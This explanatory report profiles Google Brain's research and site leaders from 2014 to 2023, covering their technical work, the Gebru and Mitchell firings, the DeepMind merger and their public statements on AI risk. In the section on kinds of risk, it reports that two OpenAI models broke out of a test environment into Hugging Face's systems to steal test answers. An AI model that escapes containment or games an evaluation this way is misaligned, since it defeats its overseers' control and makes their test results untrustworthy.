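# Google Brain's research leaders and site heads, 2014 to 2023: what they ran and what they have said about AI risk

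## What was Google Brain, and who ran its parts?

Google Brain was Google's research team for deep learning, the branch of AI in which large networks of simple computing units learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The team began in 2011 and lasted until April 2023, when Google merged it with DeepMind, the London laboratory Google had bought in 2014. Brain's researchers produced TensorFlow, a free software library for building neural networks, and the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's chatbots. Jeff Dean led the team for most of that time. The people who ran its separate lines of research and its offices under him included Samy Bengio, Zoubin Ghahramani, Quoc Le, Douglas Eck, Vincent Vanhoucke and Hugo Larochelle.

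### From one project to many groups

Brain started inside Google X, the company's unit for speculative projects, as a collaboration between Dean, his Google colleague Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng, a visiting professor from Stanford. Accounts disagree about who founded it. Some name Dean and Ng, some name Ng and Corrado, and a few include Samy Bengio, though "early member" is a safer description of him.

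Dean brought experience in large-scale computing, which neural networks turned out to need. In the 2000s he had helped build MapReduce and Bigtable, systems that spread computation and storage over thousands of servers. Search Engine Journal's *Google Chief Scientist Who Helped Build Modern Search And AI Steps Away* connects this work to DistBelief, software from 2012 that could train models with billions of parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), and later to TensorFlow. The team became known for an experiment that ran on DistBelief. Researchers trained a network on 10 million unlabeled images from YouTube videos, and parts of the network came to respond to cats. Le was the paper's lead author.

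Dean took charge of the team in 2012. The following year Google hired Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, and bought the small company he had set up with Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. By 2014 Le, Bengio and Vanhoucke were all on the team. The team then expanded into translation, speech, robotics, medical images, and art and music. In April 2018 Dean became head of all of Google's AI work, of which Brain was only one part. By 2021 he shared the leadership of Brain with Hinton and Ghahramani.

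Brain's team also worked in different cities. Google Research, the larger division that Brain belonged to in its later years, had groups in about twenty places, including Accra and Zurich. Larochelle led Brain's group in Montreal.

### What a leader could decide

A group leader ran one line of research within Brain, such as robotics or machine-made music. The leader hired for the group, guided its choice of problems, and had a large say in when results were ready to publish. A site head did much the same for one city, where the researchers might work on quite different subjects. Both jobs were more like running a university department than managing a product.

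Group leaders' authority also had limits. Google reviewed papers before they left the company, and executives could stop one. In late 2020 a Brain vice president told Timnit Gebru, co-leader of the Ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper, and in December her employment ended before anyone had warned her manager, Samy Bengio. Dean and the executives over him also controlled the computing budget, the company's public commitments on AI and the organization's structure. It is therefore much fairer to credit a group leader with his group's work than to hold him responsible for Google's policy.

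### The merger of April 2023

On April 20, 2023, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told employees that Brain and DeepMind would become one unit, Google DeepMind, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. Google said the merger was meant to speed up its work and to build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly." Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described it as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind, at a time when some employees were complaining that the rush to match ChatGPT had led to compromises on misinformation and other harms.

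Google Research continued without Brain, under James Manyika. It kept its work on algorithms, privacy and security, quantum computing, health, climate and responsible AI. Brain's staff therefore left the division that housed Google's responsible-AI work and joined a laboratory that had its own researchers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend.

Google described Dean's new position, chief scientist, as an "elevated role". It said he would report to Pichai, advise both Google Research and Google DeepMind, and lead the most important technical projects, beginning with the series of models that became Gemini. Alba and Love, citing two unnamed people familiar with the change, reported that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. The two accounts are compatible, since Dean rose in rank but gave up direct authority over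 the people he had led for a decade.

Of the six, only Ghahramani appears in the memo to staff that Google DeepMind published the same day. Hassabis wrote that Ghahramani would join the research leadership team and report to Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind researcher. Ghahramani would also help pick the members of a new Scientific Board, led by Kavukcuoglu, that would oversee the direction of research across the merged laboratory.

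| Name | What he ran at Brain | Years | Posts since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samy Bengio | A large part of Brain's research staff, including the Ethical AI team | On the team by 2014; left in April 2021 | Apple, AI research (2021) |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | Bengio's former responsibilities, as one of Brain's top leaders | 2021 to 2023 | Google DeepMind, research leadership (2023) |
| Quoc Le | Group leader, large neural networks and language | From the first years to 2023 | Google DeepMind (2023) |
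| Douglas Eck | Group leader, machine-made music and art (the Magenta project) | Magenta from 2016 | Google DeepMind (2023) |
| Vincent Vanhoucke | Group leader, robotics | On the team by 2014; to 2023 | Google DeepMind (2023), later Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company |
| Hugo Larochelle | Site head, Montreal | 2016 to 2023 | Google DeepMind (2023), then scientific director of Mila, a Montreal AI institute (2025) |

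The last column records moves, with years where they are well established. For Ghahramani, Le and Eck, the latest entry is the merger, which happened more than three years ago, so it does not establish where they work in late 2026.

### Kinds of risk, and what counts as a view

"AI risk" covers several largely unrelated worries, and a person can hold one strongly while dismissing the rest.

Present harms are the damage that existing systems can do: a hiring tool that marks down women, a chatbot that invents facts, a music generator trained on songs whose writers never agreed to it. Physical safety is a concern whenever a learned program controls a machine. A robot arm that misjudges where a person is standing can injure that person, even if the program isn't very intelligent. Loss-of-control risk is the danger that advanced AI acts against human wishes and cannot be stopped, with human extinction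 as the worst case. For a long time this risk was only a matter of argument, but it is less so now. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Hugging Face contained the intrusion, so the loss of control wasn't permanent, but the models had done something their developers neither wanted nor foresaw.

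A robotics researcher who talks at length about safety may mean preventing collisions, and someone who led an ethics team may mean preventing bias. It would be a mistake to read either as taking a position on whether AI could cause human extinction.

A stated view is something a person said, wrote or signed in their own name. Company language does not count, so the phrase "bold and responsible", which Google repeated in its announcements of the merger, is not evidence of what Ghahramani or Le believed. Research topics are also weak evidence, since people study robots or language models for many reasons.

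### Who signed what

Four well-known public statements on AI appeared between 2015 and 2025. Of the six people, only Vanhoucke is confirmed to have signed one. For three of the four statements, the check covered only short lists of prominent signatories, not the full lists.

Vanhoucke signed the earliest and mildest of the open letters. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists him among its prominent signatories as "Google, AI researcher," alongside Hinton, Sutskever and Hassabis. The Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, announced the letter on January 11 (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*), though the page now carries an October date. The signers recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and wrote: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They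 did not mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down, and the research they recommended ranged from economics and law to computer security. Vanhoucke's signature is good evidence that he thought such work worthwhile in 2015, but it reveals little about which dangers worried him. The other five are not on the list of prominent signatories, but that list has only 86 of the 11,251 signatures, so any of them could also have signed.

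The pause letter of March 22, 2023 went much further, calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 signers in the first days, and the Future of Life Institute later showed 31,810. None of the six is among the leading names, which included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but they could be among the more than 31,000 others.

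The best evidence that the six were absent from such lists comes from the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, also from 2023, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2024, its list of signatories had many hundreds of names and included none of the six, though it ended in a "Show More" button and may have been incomplete. The Bengio near the top is Yoshua, Samy's brother. Many people from Google did sign, including Hassabis, Manyika, the research vice presidents Jay Yagnik and Yossi Matias, and Jason Hickey, who headed Google Research's office in Accra, a job similar to Larochelle's.

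The Future of Life Institute released the last and most drastic of the four statements on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names about two dozen signers, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. None of the six is among those named, but the full list is far longer.

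### Why a missing name shows little

Even if none of the other five appear on the complete lists, we could infer little from that about their views on AI risk. Each statement pairs a worry with a remedy, or at least with a ranking of priorities, and a researcher can share the worry but reject the rest. Someone who takes loss of control seriously might still think a six-month pause pointless, or a ban on superintelligence impossible to enforce. People also miss emails, distrust petitions, or don't want to be associated with the other signatories.

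Fear of an employer is a weaker explanation than it looks, at least for the extinction statement, because Google's own executives signed it. One of them, Lila Ibrahim, who was Google DeepMind's chief operating officer when she signed, was still defending the decision three years later. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, quotes her as putting the chance of extinction at "not zero" and calling it irresponsible not to discuss the subject. But people lower down may not feel as free to speak as a chief operating officer.

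In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," which asked the US government to support the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Nolan reported that Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, was one of them. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the list from July 28. It has 1,134 signatories, 191 of them from Google. Almost a quarter of the signatories (267) are anonymous, so a search by name cannot find them. None of the six appears in the first third of the copy. Larochelle, at Mila by then, would not have been eligible, since the statement was for employees of frontier AI companies.

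A list of signatories is better evidence of who signed than of who didn't. The Future of Life Institute confirms email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the names before it publishes them, so Vanhoucke's signature is probably genuine.

The leadership above the six has since changed again. According to Search Engine Journal, in August 2026 Dean left Google after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, a company that will use AI to speed up scientific research; Hassabis became Alphabet's chief scientist and chair of Google DeepMind; and Kavukcuoglu took over running the laboratory day to day.

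## What did Samy Bengio and Zoubin Ghahramani manage, and what have they said about AI's dangers?

Samy Bengio ran much of Brain's research under Jeff Dean until early 2021, and Zoubin Ghahramani did the same from that year until the merger. Both have written about how learning systems go wrong, mostly in technical papers. Bengio also publicly defended Timnit Gebru when Google forced her out. Neither is known to have commented publicly on loss-of-control risk.

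### Bengio's 14 years at Google

Bengio joined Google in 2007 from IDIAP, a Swiss research institute, where he had co-written Torch, an early free library for machine learning. According to Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings*, he was one of the first employees on the Brain project.

Accounts differ on how many people Samy Bengio managed. The National's *In blow to Google, AI research manager leaves after two colleagues ousted* says he managed "hundreds of researchers". Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021), in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*, wrote only that he had most recently managed "some researchers". Both are versions of one Bloomberg story, and The National's is probably the later and fuller one because it includes more reactions from colleagues. *Samy Bengio*, a speaker biography from the machine learning conference ICLR,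 describes him as "heading the Google Brain team". That overstates his rank, at least by the end, since in late 2020 he reported to Megan Kacholia, a vice president, and Dean had authority over both of them.

Samy Bengio's brother Yoshua shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Smith (2019) interviewed the brothers together about their family, their early joint research and the challenges they saw ahead. Although they have worked closely, Yoshua's warnings about AI are not evidence of Samy's views.

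### Fooling a camera

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine will misclassify it. By 2016 researchers could make one by editing the pixels of a digital image, but someone attacking a robot or a security camera usually can't edit the machine's input directly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether altered images would still be misclassified after being printed and photographed.

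They used Inception v3, an image classifier, and pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand categories. Their simplest attack, the "fast" method, works out for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then shifts every value by the same small amount in that direction:

X′ = X + ε · sign(∇J(X, y))

Here X is the image, y its correct label, J the network's error and ∇J the direction in which the error grows fastest. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the researchers kept ε at 16 or less, a change that people see as faint noise if they notice it. Two other methods took many small steps instead of one. The more aggressive one pushed each image toward the category the network gave the lowest probability, so that the network might label a dog as an airplane.

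The researchers printed the images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light, and gave the cropped photos to the network. They used 102 randomly chosen images for each setting. The table shows how often the network's top prediction was correct when ε was 16.

| Attack | Clean, digital | Clean, photographed | Altered, digital | Altered, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
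| Fast | 85.3% | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Many small steps | 81.4% | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Least likely category | 79.4% | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The fast attack worked almost as well on photos of printed images as on the digital files. The least-likely-category attack was nearly perfect on digital files but lost most of its effectiveness on the photos, probably because printing and photography destroy the fine patterns it relies on. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that an attacker using the fast method could expect the network to misclassify about two thirds of the images. That figure includes errors the network would have made anyway, since it misclassified a fifth of the clean photos. The attack itself added about 43 percentage points of error.

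An attacker who can choose the image does much better. The researchers also tested images that the network had classified correctly when clean but misclassified with at least 80% confidence once altered. When these were printed and photographed, the network recognized only 5.1% of those altered by the fast method.

In most of these experiments the attacker had full knowledge of the network, though some of the printed images also fooled a phone app that ran a different model. The camera always faced the page roughly head-on. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), other researchers called this the first work on physical-world adversarial examples, but noted that it had not tested rotation, zoom or solid objects. Their method produced examples, including three-dimensional ones, that kept working under such changes.

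Bengio and his co-authors wrote that adversarial examples "pose security concerns", and mentioned robots and video surveillance among the systems that depend on cameras. This is a view about safety, but it concerns people attacking machines and has little bearing on whether machines might escape human control.

### Learning nonsense perfectly

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues studied why neural networks work on examples that weren't in their training data. The usual explanation was that networks don't simply memorize their training data because their design limits what they can represent, or because they are trained with regularizers, techniques that discourage memorization. The researchers tested this explanation by training networks on data that contained no pattern to learn.

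They took CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one, so a ship might be labeled "frog". They then trained standard networks on it without changing any other setting. One of these, a small version of Inception with about 1.6 million parameters, learned the random labels with 100% accuracy but scored 9.78% on new pictures, about what guessing would give. With the true labels and no regularizers, the same network also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on new pictures.

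The result held at larger scale on ImageNet, where a network learned 95.2% of a million random labels. Networks could even fit images of pure noise.

Regularizers mattered less than the textbook account suggested. When the researchers trained the small Inception on true labels, adding two common regularizers raised its score on new pictures only from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, the network still learned about 90% of the random labels with regularizers on. However, AlexNet, an older design, failed to learn random labels with one of the regularizers.

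This was a problem for the theory of the time. One standard measure, Rademacher complexity, measures how well the best model of a given type can match labels assigned by coin flips. A low value guarantees that performance in training will carry over to new data. If the networks can match any labels, the value is near its maximum of 1 and provides no such guarantee. The researchers also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can match any labeling of n examples, where d is the number of values describing each example.

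A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that a network has learned anything useful. To judge its reliability, developers have to test it on new data, and a test only covers the conditions it samples. The theoretical puzzle has lasted, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from the random-label experiment.

### Gebru's exit, December 2020

Bengio's best-known connection with AI's harms is overseeing the Ethical AI team, a group of about a dozen people within Brain. Margaret Mitchell formed the team in late 2017, and Gebru joined her as co-leader in September 2018. Both reported to Bengio and came to see him as an ally, according to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021). The team persuaded Google to limit its face-recognition service to public figures, and invented "model cards", short documents that describe where an AI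 system works well and where it fails.

In autumn 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and others wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. MIT Technology Review (2020) obtained a draft, which described the risks of large language models, systems trained on huge amounts of text. The paper reported no new experiments and drew on earlier research about the energy such models consume and the racist or sexist language they can pick up from the web. Google was already using one of these models, BERT, in its search engine.

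In late November Kacholia told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Kacholia also gave Bengio a list of objections and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. Gebru wrote a six-page reply, then told Kacholia she would remove her own name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and set up a more open process. Otherwise she would leave once she had made arrangements for her team. The same day she emailed a list for women at Brain, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity. The next night Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment, citing parts of the email to the women's list.

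Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces Gebru's message to the list and Dean's to staff. Dean wrote that the authors had given one day's notice for a review that needed two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He added that Google had accepted Gebru's resignation. Gebru said that more than 30 researchers had received the paper for comment, and that the company's public relations and policy staff had known about it before she wrote it.

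"Fired" is closer to what happened to Gebru than "resigned", though Google still maintains that she resigned. She had offered to leave under certain conditions, but by Dean's own account she meant to agree on a date, and Google ended her employment before they had agreed on one. Dean's complaints about the paper also do little to explain such haste, since authors normally fix missing citations by revising, and the conference later accepted the paper.

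Bengio publicly sided with Gebru, writing on Facebook that he was stunned and that nobody had consulted him before removing someone he managed. NBC Boston quotes him as writing, "I stand by you, Timnit." Silicon Republic reported that he also called himself "a strong supporter of her scientific work". This is the closest he has come on record to giving a view on AI's present harms. It shows that he valued research on them, though he did not say which of the paper's criticisms he accepted.

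On December 16 the Ethical AI team sent its demands to Pichai. *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020) reported that the team wanted Gebru back in a higher position, apologies from Dean and Kacholia, and Kacholia out of its chain of command. According to *Google staff demand exec step aside after ethicist's firing* (Dastin and Dave, 2020), one grievance was that Kacholia had allegedly kept Bengio out of the decision. More than 2,600 Google employees had already signed a petition for academic freedom.

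### Mitchell's dismissal and the reorganization, February 2021

In January Google locked Mitchell out of its network. She had used a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. On February 18 the company put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of a new center for responsible AI that took in the Ethical AI team and several others. Google fired Mitchell the next day.

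Google said it fired Mitchell for copying confidential business documents and other employees' private data, according to Kahn (2021), *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Both accounts may be accurate, since someone can break a security rule while gathering evidence of discrimination, but they conflict over why Google punished her so severely.

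The reorganization gave the team part of what it had asked for, because Kacholia lost authority over these researchers, according to *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021). But Bengio lost the team too. Croak told staff that Google wanted a manager who could concentrate on the subject, which had been only a small part of Bengio's job. That is believable, since he managed hundreds of researchers and the ethics team had only a dozen, but the team's most senior defender still no longer managed it.

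In *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google* (Moghadam, 2021), Croak described a young field full of conflict and asked, "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" She hoped for a more diplomatic conversation. On the day Google dismissed Mitchell, Dean told staff he was sorry that the company had not handled Gebru's exit "with more sensitivity", though NDTV noted that he did not apologize to her directly. He promised clearer rules for approving papers but left open whether the ethics researchers could criticize technology that Google sells. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) later listed a revised review process and specialist staff for sensitive departures among the changes made after "a prominent researcher left".

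### Bengio's resignation, and Apple

Bengio resigned on April 6, 2021, effective April 28. In his farewell email, he wrote that he was leaving for "other exciting opportunities" and praised his team for improving the understanding of machine learning "and its impact on the world". He did not name Gebru or Mitchell. Anonymous sources familiar with the matter told Reuters that the firings had influenced his decision.

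The firings probably contributed to Samy Bengio's departure, given what he had written in December, but it is impossible to tell how much. Google had also just reduced his responsibilities, and Apple hired him within a month. Calling his departure a protest resignation goes beyond anything he said himself.

Samy Bengio is a senior director of machine learning research at Apple. He co-wrote *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), an Apple study of models trained to reason step by step. The models solved puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi up to a certain size, but failed almost completely on larger ones. Critics replied that some of the larger puzzles needed longer answers than the models could give, and that others had no solution. The study continues Bengio's older interest in where neural networks break down, but it deals with the limits of 2025's models and does not assess how dangerous AI might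 become.

### Ghahramani's route to the top of Brain

Ghahramani had spent most of his career in universities. After a doctorate at MIT he worked with Hinton in Toronto, then taught in London and at Cambridge, where he is a professor of information engineering. In 2014 he co-founded a start-up, Geometric Intelligence. Uber bought it two years later and made him its chief scientist. In May 2020, as the pandemic hurt its business, Uber announced that it would close its AI laboratory. Yuan, writing for the AI news site Synced, reported in September that Ghahramani had joined Brain's leadership.

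Biographies give Ghahramani different titles for this period. He arrived in 2020 as a senior research director and became a vice president of research in 2021, when he took over Bengio's former responsibilities. At least one later Google biography kept the older title, most likely because nobody had updated it. Some accounts say that he headed Brain until the 2023 merger. That fairly describes who ran the team from day to day, since Dean by then oversaw all of Google's AI research.

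In 2025, two years after the merger, a speaker biography from MIT Technology Review still described him as a vice president at Google DeepMind.

### His case for representing uncertainty

Ghahramani's best-known statement of how AI should work is his 2015 review article in *Nature*, *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence*. He argued that a learning system should track its uncertainty, and that probability theory provides the rules for doing so.

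Ordinary training searches for one good setting of a network's parameters and throws the alternatives away. A probabilistic system keeps many possible settings and gives each a weight, using Bayes' rule:

P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) · P(θ) / P(D)

Here θ is a setting of the parameters and D is the data. P(θ) is how plausible the setting seemed beforehand, and P(D | θ) is how well that setting predicts the data. Dividing by P(D) makes the weights add up to one. The system predicts by averaging the answers of all the settings according to their weights.

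Suppose a hospital trains such a system on X-rays from one type of machine and then shows it an image from another. Settings that gave the same answer on the old images may give different answers on the new one. Their average is then close to even, and the hospital can send the image to a doctor. A network with a single setting has no other answers to compare, and may give a wrong answer with high confidence. For their second test, Bengio and his co-authors selected altered images that the network got wrong with at least 80% confidence.

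The main obstacle is that a large network has far too many possible settings to average over, so researchers have to approximate. Much of Ghahramani's technical work concerns variational methods, which replace the true set of weights with a simpler one that a computer can handle. A deeper limitation is that the system can only weigh the possibilities its designers gave it. If none of them resembles reality, it can still give a wrong answer with high confidence.

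In the article, Ghahramani gives a clear view of what makes a learning system trustworthy, but he wrote it as a guide to methods, not a warning. He was also a founding deputy director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that studies AI's effects on society, including long-term ones. He presumably thought those questions deserved serious study, but we can't tell from the role how he would answer them. In 2023 he led the British government's Future of Compute Review, on the country's need for computing power.

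In May 2023, weeks after Google Brain's merger with DeepMind, Google announced its language model PaLM 2 in a post under Ghahramani's name. He wrote mainly about its abilities in languages, reasoning and code, and mentioned responsibility only in the general terms Google was using elsewhere that spring.

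## What did Quoc Le, Douglas Eck and Vincent Vanhoucke build, and what have they said about its risks?

Samy Bengio and Zoubin Ghahramani managed researchers across most of Brain, while Quoc Le ran its work on language, Douglas Eck its work on art, and Vincent Vanhoucke its work on robots. Le has warned that AI will take over many jobs. Eck talks mainly about what it can do for artists. Vanhoucke's research dealt with getting robots to act sensibly in places like kitchens.

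### Le and the network that designs networks

Le, who comes from Hue in Vietnam, spent much of his time at Brain on language. In 2014 he, Ilya Sutskever and Oriol Vinyals published a method in which one network processes a sentence and another produces its translation. AI Frontiers' *An Unassuming Genius* (2018) also credits him with doc2vec, which turns a document of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers.

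Designing a good neural network took expertise and time, because someone had to decide how many layers to use and how to connect them. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used another network, the controller, to generate designs instead.

The controller designs a network one choice at a time. For each layer, it picks the height and width of the filters (small pattern detectors that slide across an image), the number of filters, and which earlier layers to connect. A computer then builds the network, trains it on 45,000 pictures from CIFAR10, the collection used in the random-label experiment, and tests it on 5,000 others. The controller's reward is the accuracy on those 5,000, cubed to give extra weight to differences among the best designs.

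The controller then changes its own parameters, θ, so that successful designs become more likely. For a batch of m designs, it moves them in this direction:

(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | earlier choices; θ) · (Rₖ − b)

Here aₜ is the t-th choice in design k, Rₖ is the reward for that design, and b is a running average of earlier results. If a design beats the average, Rₖ − b is positive and the probability of every choice in it goes up. If it does worse, those probabilities go down. There is no need to work out which choices made the difference, because over thousands of designs the good choices appear more often in the designs that score well.

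Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks in all, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. The best final network misclassified 3.65% of CIFAR10's test pictures. A comparable human design had an error rate of 3.74%, but a more refined version of it reached 3.46%. Zoph and Le also did part of the design themselves. They fixed the position of two layers before the search, and afterward they added 40 filters to every layer, which cut the error from 4.47% to 3.65%.

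The result on text was more impressive. The controller designed a component for networks that predict the next word in Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. It tried about 15,000 of some 6 × 10¹⁶ possible designs. The researchers compared them by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The best design reached 62.4, beating the previous record of 66.0. The controller also did better than random search, so its success came from learning and not just from trying many designs.

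*Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey of the field, puts the running time at three to four weeks on those 800 processors. Few laboratories could have afforded that much computing, but methods that needed much less soon followed.

### Meena, the chatbot Google kept to itself

Le's group later used an evolutionary search to improve the transformer, and a chatbot called Meena used the improved version. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) reports that Meena had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation, which took 30 days on 2,048 cores of Google's own AI chips. Le was listed last of the paper's eleven authors, the usual place for a senior researcher.

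To measure how human Meena seemed, the researchers had crowd workers chat with it for 14 to 28 turns and judge whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. They used both criteria because dull replies can still make sense. In a separate test, a dummy program answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Its replies made sense 70% of the time but were never specific. The final score is the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific.

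People talking to each other scored 86%, and Meena scored 79%. Mitsuku and Cleverbot, the best of the other chatbots, scored 56%. A plainer version of Meena scored 72%. The full version improved on this with a better way of choosing among candidate replies and a rule against repetition, since about a third of the plainer version's conversations had contained repetition.

Versions of Meena that predicted words better, as measured by perplexity, also got higher scores from people. Perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in those scores, which suggested that developers could make a chatbot more human-like just by improving its word predictions.

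However, the score did not directly measure whether replies were true. In one chat Meena made a joke about a cow going to Harvard to study "bovine sciences". But when the researchers asked why it liked the ocean, one of its answers was that it had moved to Hawaii and was studying marine biology. An invented life story can be sensible and specific, so a chatbot can score well while misleading people.

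Google did not let the public try Meena. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that safety and bias were a key focus, and that because of the difficulties involved they were not releasing a demo for the time being. They were still weighing the risks and benefits of sharing the model. They already used filters to remove offensive messages from the training data and to block toxic replies before anyone saw them. Le had some responsibility for the project, since the post thanks him and Samy Bengio for "leadership support", but the explanation is weak evidence of his own view because he didn't write it.

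Meena evolved into LaMDA, according to *Thang Luong*, Google Research's profile of one of its creators. Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022) describes a separate safety score for the system, which its developers trained to avoid harming users or reinforcing unfair bias. LaMDA then powered the first version of Bard, the public chatbot that became Gemini.

### What Le expects AI to do to jobs

Le's own comments on risk are mostly about jobs. In a 2025 interview with VOV World, the foreign service of Vietnamese state radio, he predicted that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, would "even replace workers". He thought programmers would be the most affected, which is serious for Vietnam because it does a lot of programming for foreign companies. In the longer term he expected agents to do most computer work, including slides and documents, better than people.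 He expected manual work to take longer to replace because it needs robots.

In *AI is a huge opportunity for Vietnam*, Hà quotes Le comparing AI to an undercurrent that will become "a tsunami that will sweep everything away". Le meant this partly as encouragement. He argued that other countries would hold on to their current jobs, and that Vietnam could get ahead of them by investing in AI education and setting up a high-level advisory council. So Le takes job losses seriously, but he wants countries to adapt quickly rather than slow the technology down. He is not known to have commented publicly on loss-of-control risk.

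### Discovery Loop

In August 2026 Le left Google with Jeff Dean, Vinyals and Sanjay Ghemawat, Dean's longtime collaborator, to found Discovery Loop, as Constantin reported in *Google DeepMind shakeup* (2026). The company aims to automate the research cycle of proposing an idea, running an experiment, studying the result and deciding what to try next. Liu Jia's *Unemployed for Only One Second* (2026), written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that it will start with its own machine learning algorithms and move on later to chip design, biology, drugs and materials.

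This is a much more ambitious version of what Le did with Zoph. Their controller could only choose from options that people had written, whereas Discovery Loop wants AI to help write the options. People who worry about loss of control often single out AI that improves AI, because its abilities might grow faster than anyone can test them. According to Liu, Le concedes that models are still not very good at coming up with ideas that are both new and worth trying, which limits how far this can go at present. At first people and AI will propose ideas together, but the company intends to automate more of the process over time.

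Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, according to Ifeng's *After Leaving Google, the "AI Godfather" Starts a Company* (2026). Its directors must therefore balance a stated public purpose against profit. This duty leaves them a lot of freedom and does not replace a specific policy on testing or oversight.

### Eck, Magenta and NSynth

Eck started Magenta in 2016. By 2017, he had been studying AI and music for about 15 years, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's AI Can Write Beautiful Songs* (2017). In TTBOOK's *Douglas Eck*, a profile for an American public radio program, he described the project's question as "Can machines make music and art? If so, how? If not, why not?" He wanted Magenta to produce free tools to help creative people be more creative.

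One of these tools was NSynth, a neural network that learns to make musical notes from examples, whereas an ordinary synthesizer builds them from electronic oscillators or plays back recordings. *Neural Audio Synthesis of Musical Notes with WaveNet Autoencoders* (2017), which Eck co-wrote, describes the network and its training set of about 300,000 four-second notes from about 1,000 instruments.

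A four-second note recorded at 16,000 measurements a second is a list of 64,000 numbers. The first half of NSynth, the encoder, compresses this list into a code of 2,000 numbers that captures the character of the sound. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the note using WaveNet, a DeepMind design that predicts each measurement from the code and the measurements before it. Training adjusts both halves until the rebuilt note is close to the original.

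A musician can then average the codes for a flute and a bass and run the result through the decoder. This produces one sound with traits of both, whereas playing the two recordings together would sound like two instruments. The method is slow because every second of sound takes 16,000 predictions.

### MusicLM and copied music

NSynth learned from single notes, so copying was less of a worry than it became once systems learned from finished music. Google's MusicLM, from January 2023, turns a written description into music that stays coherent for several minutes. Its developers trained it on 280,000 hours of recordings. Two of Eck's Magenta colleagues, Jesse Engel and Adam Roberts, co-wrote *MusicLM* (2023), but Eck did not.

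MusicLM first generates a rough outline of a piece, a series of codes for features such as melody and rhythm, and then fills in the sound. To test for copying, the researchers gave it up to ten seconds of a training recording, had it continue the outline for five seconds, and compared the result with the real continuation. Fewer than 0.2% of the continuations matched exactly, and about 1% matched approximately. The test made copying more likely than in ordinary use, because most users don't supply the opening of an existing song. However, it checked only the outline, so it could have missed copying in the finished sound.

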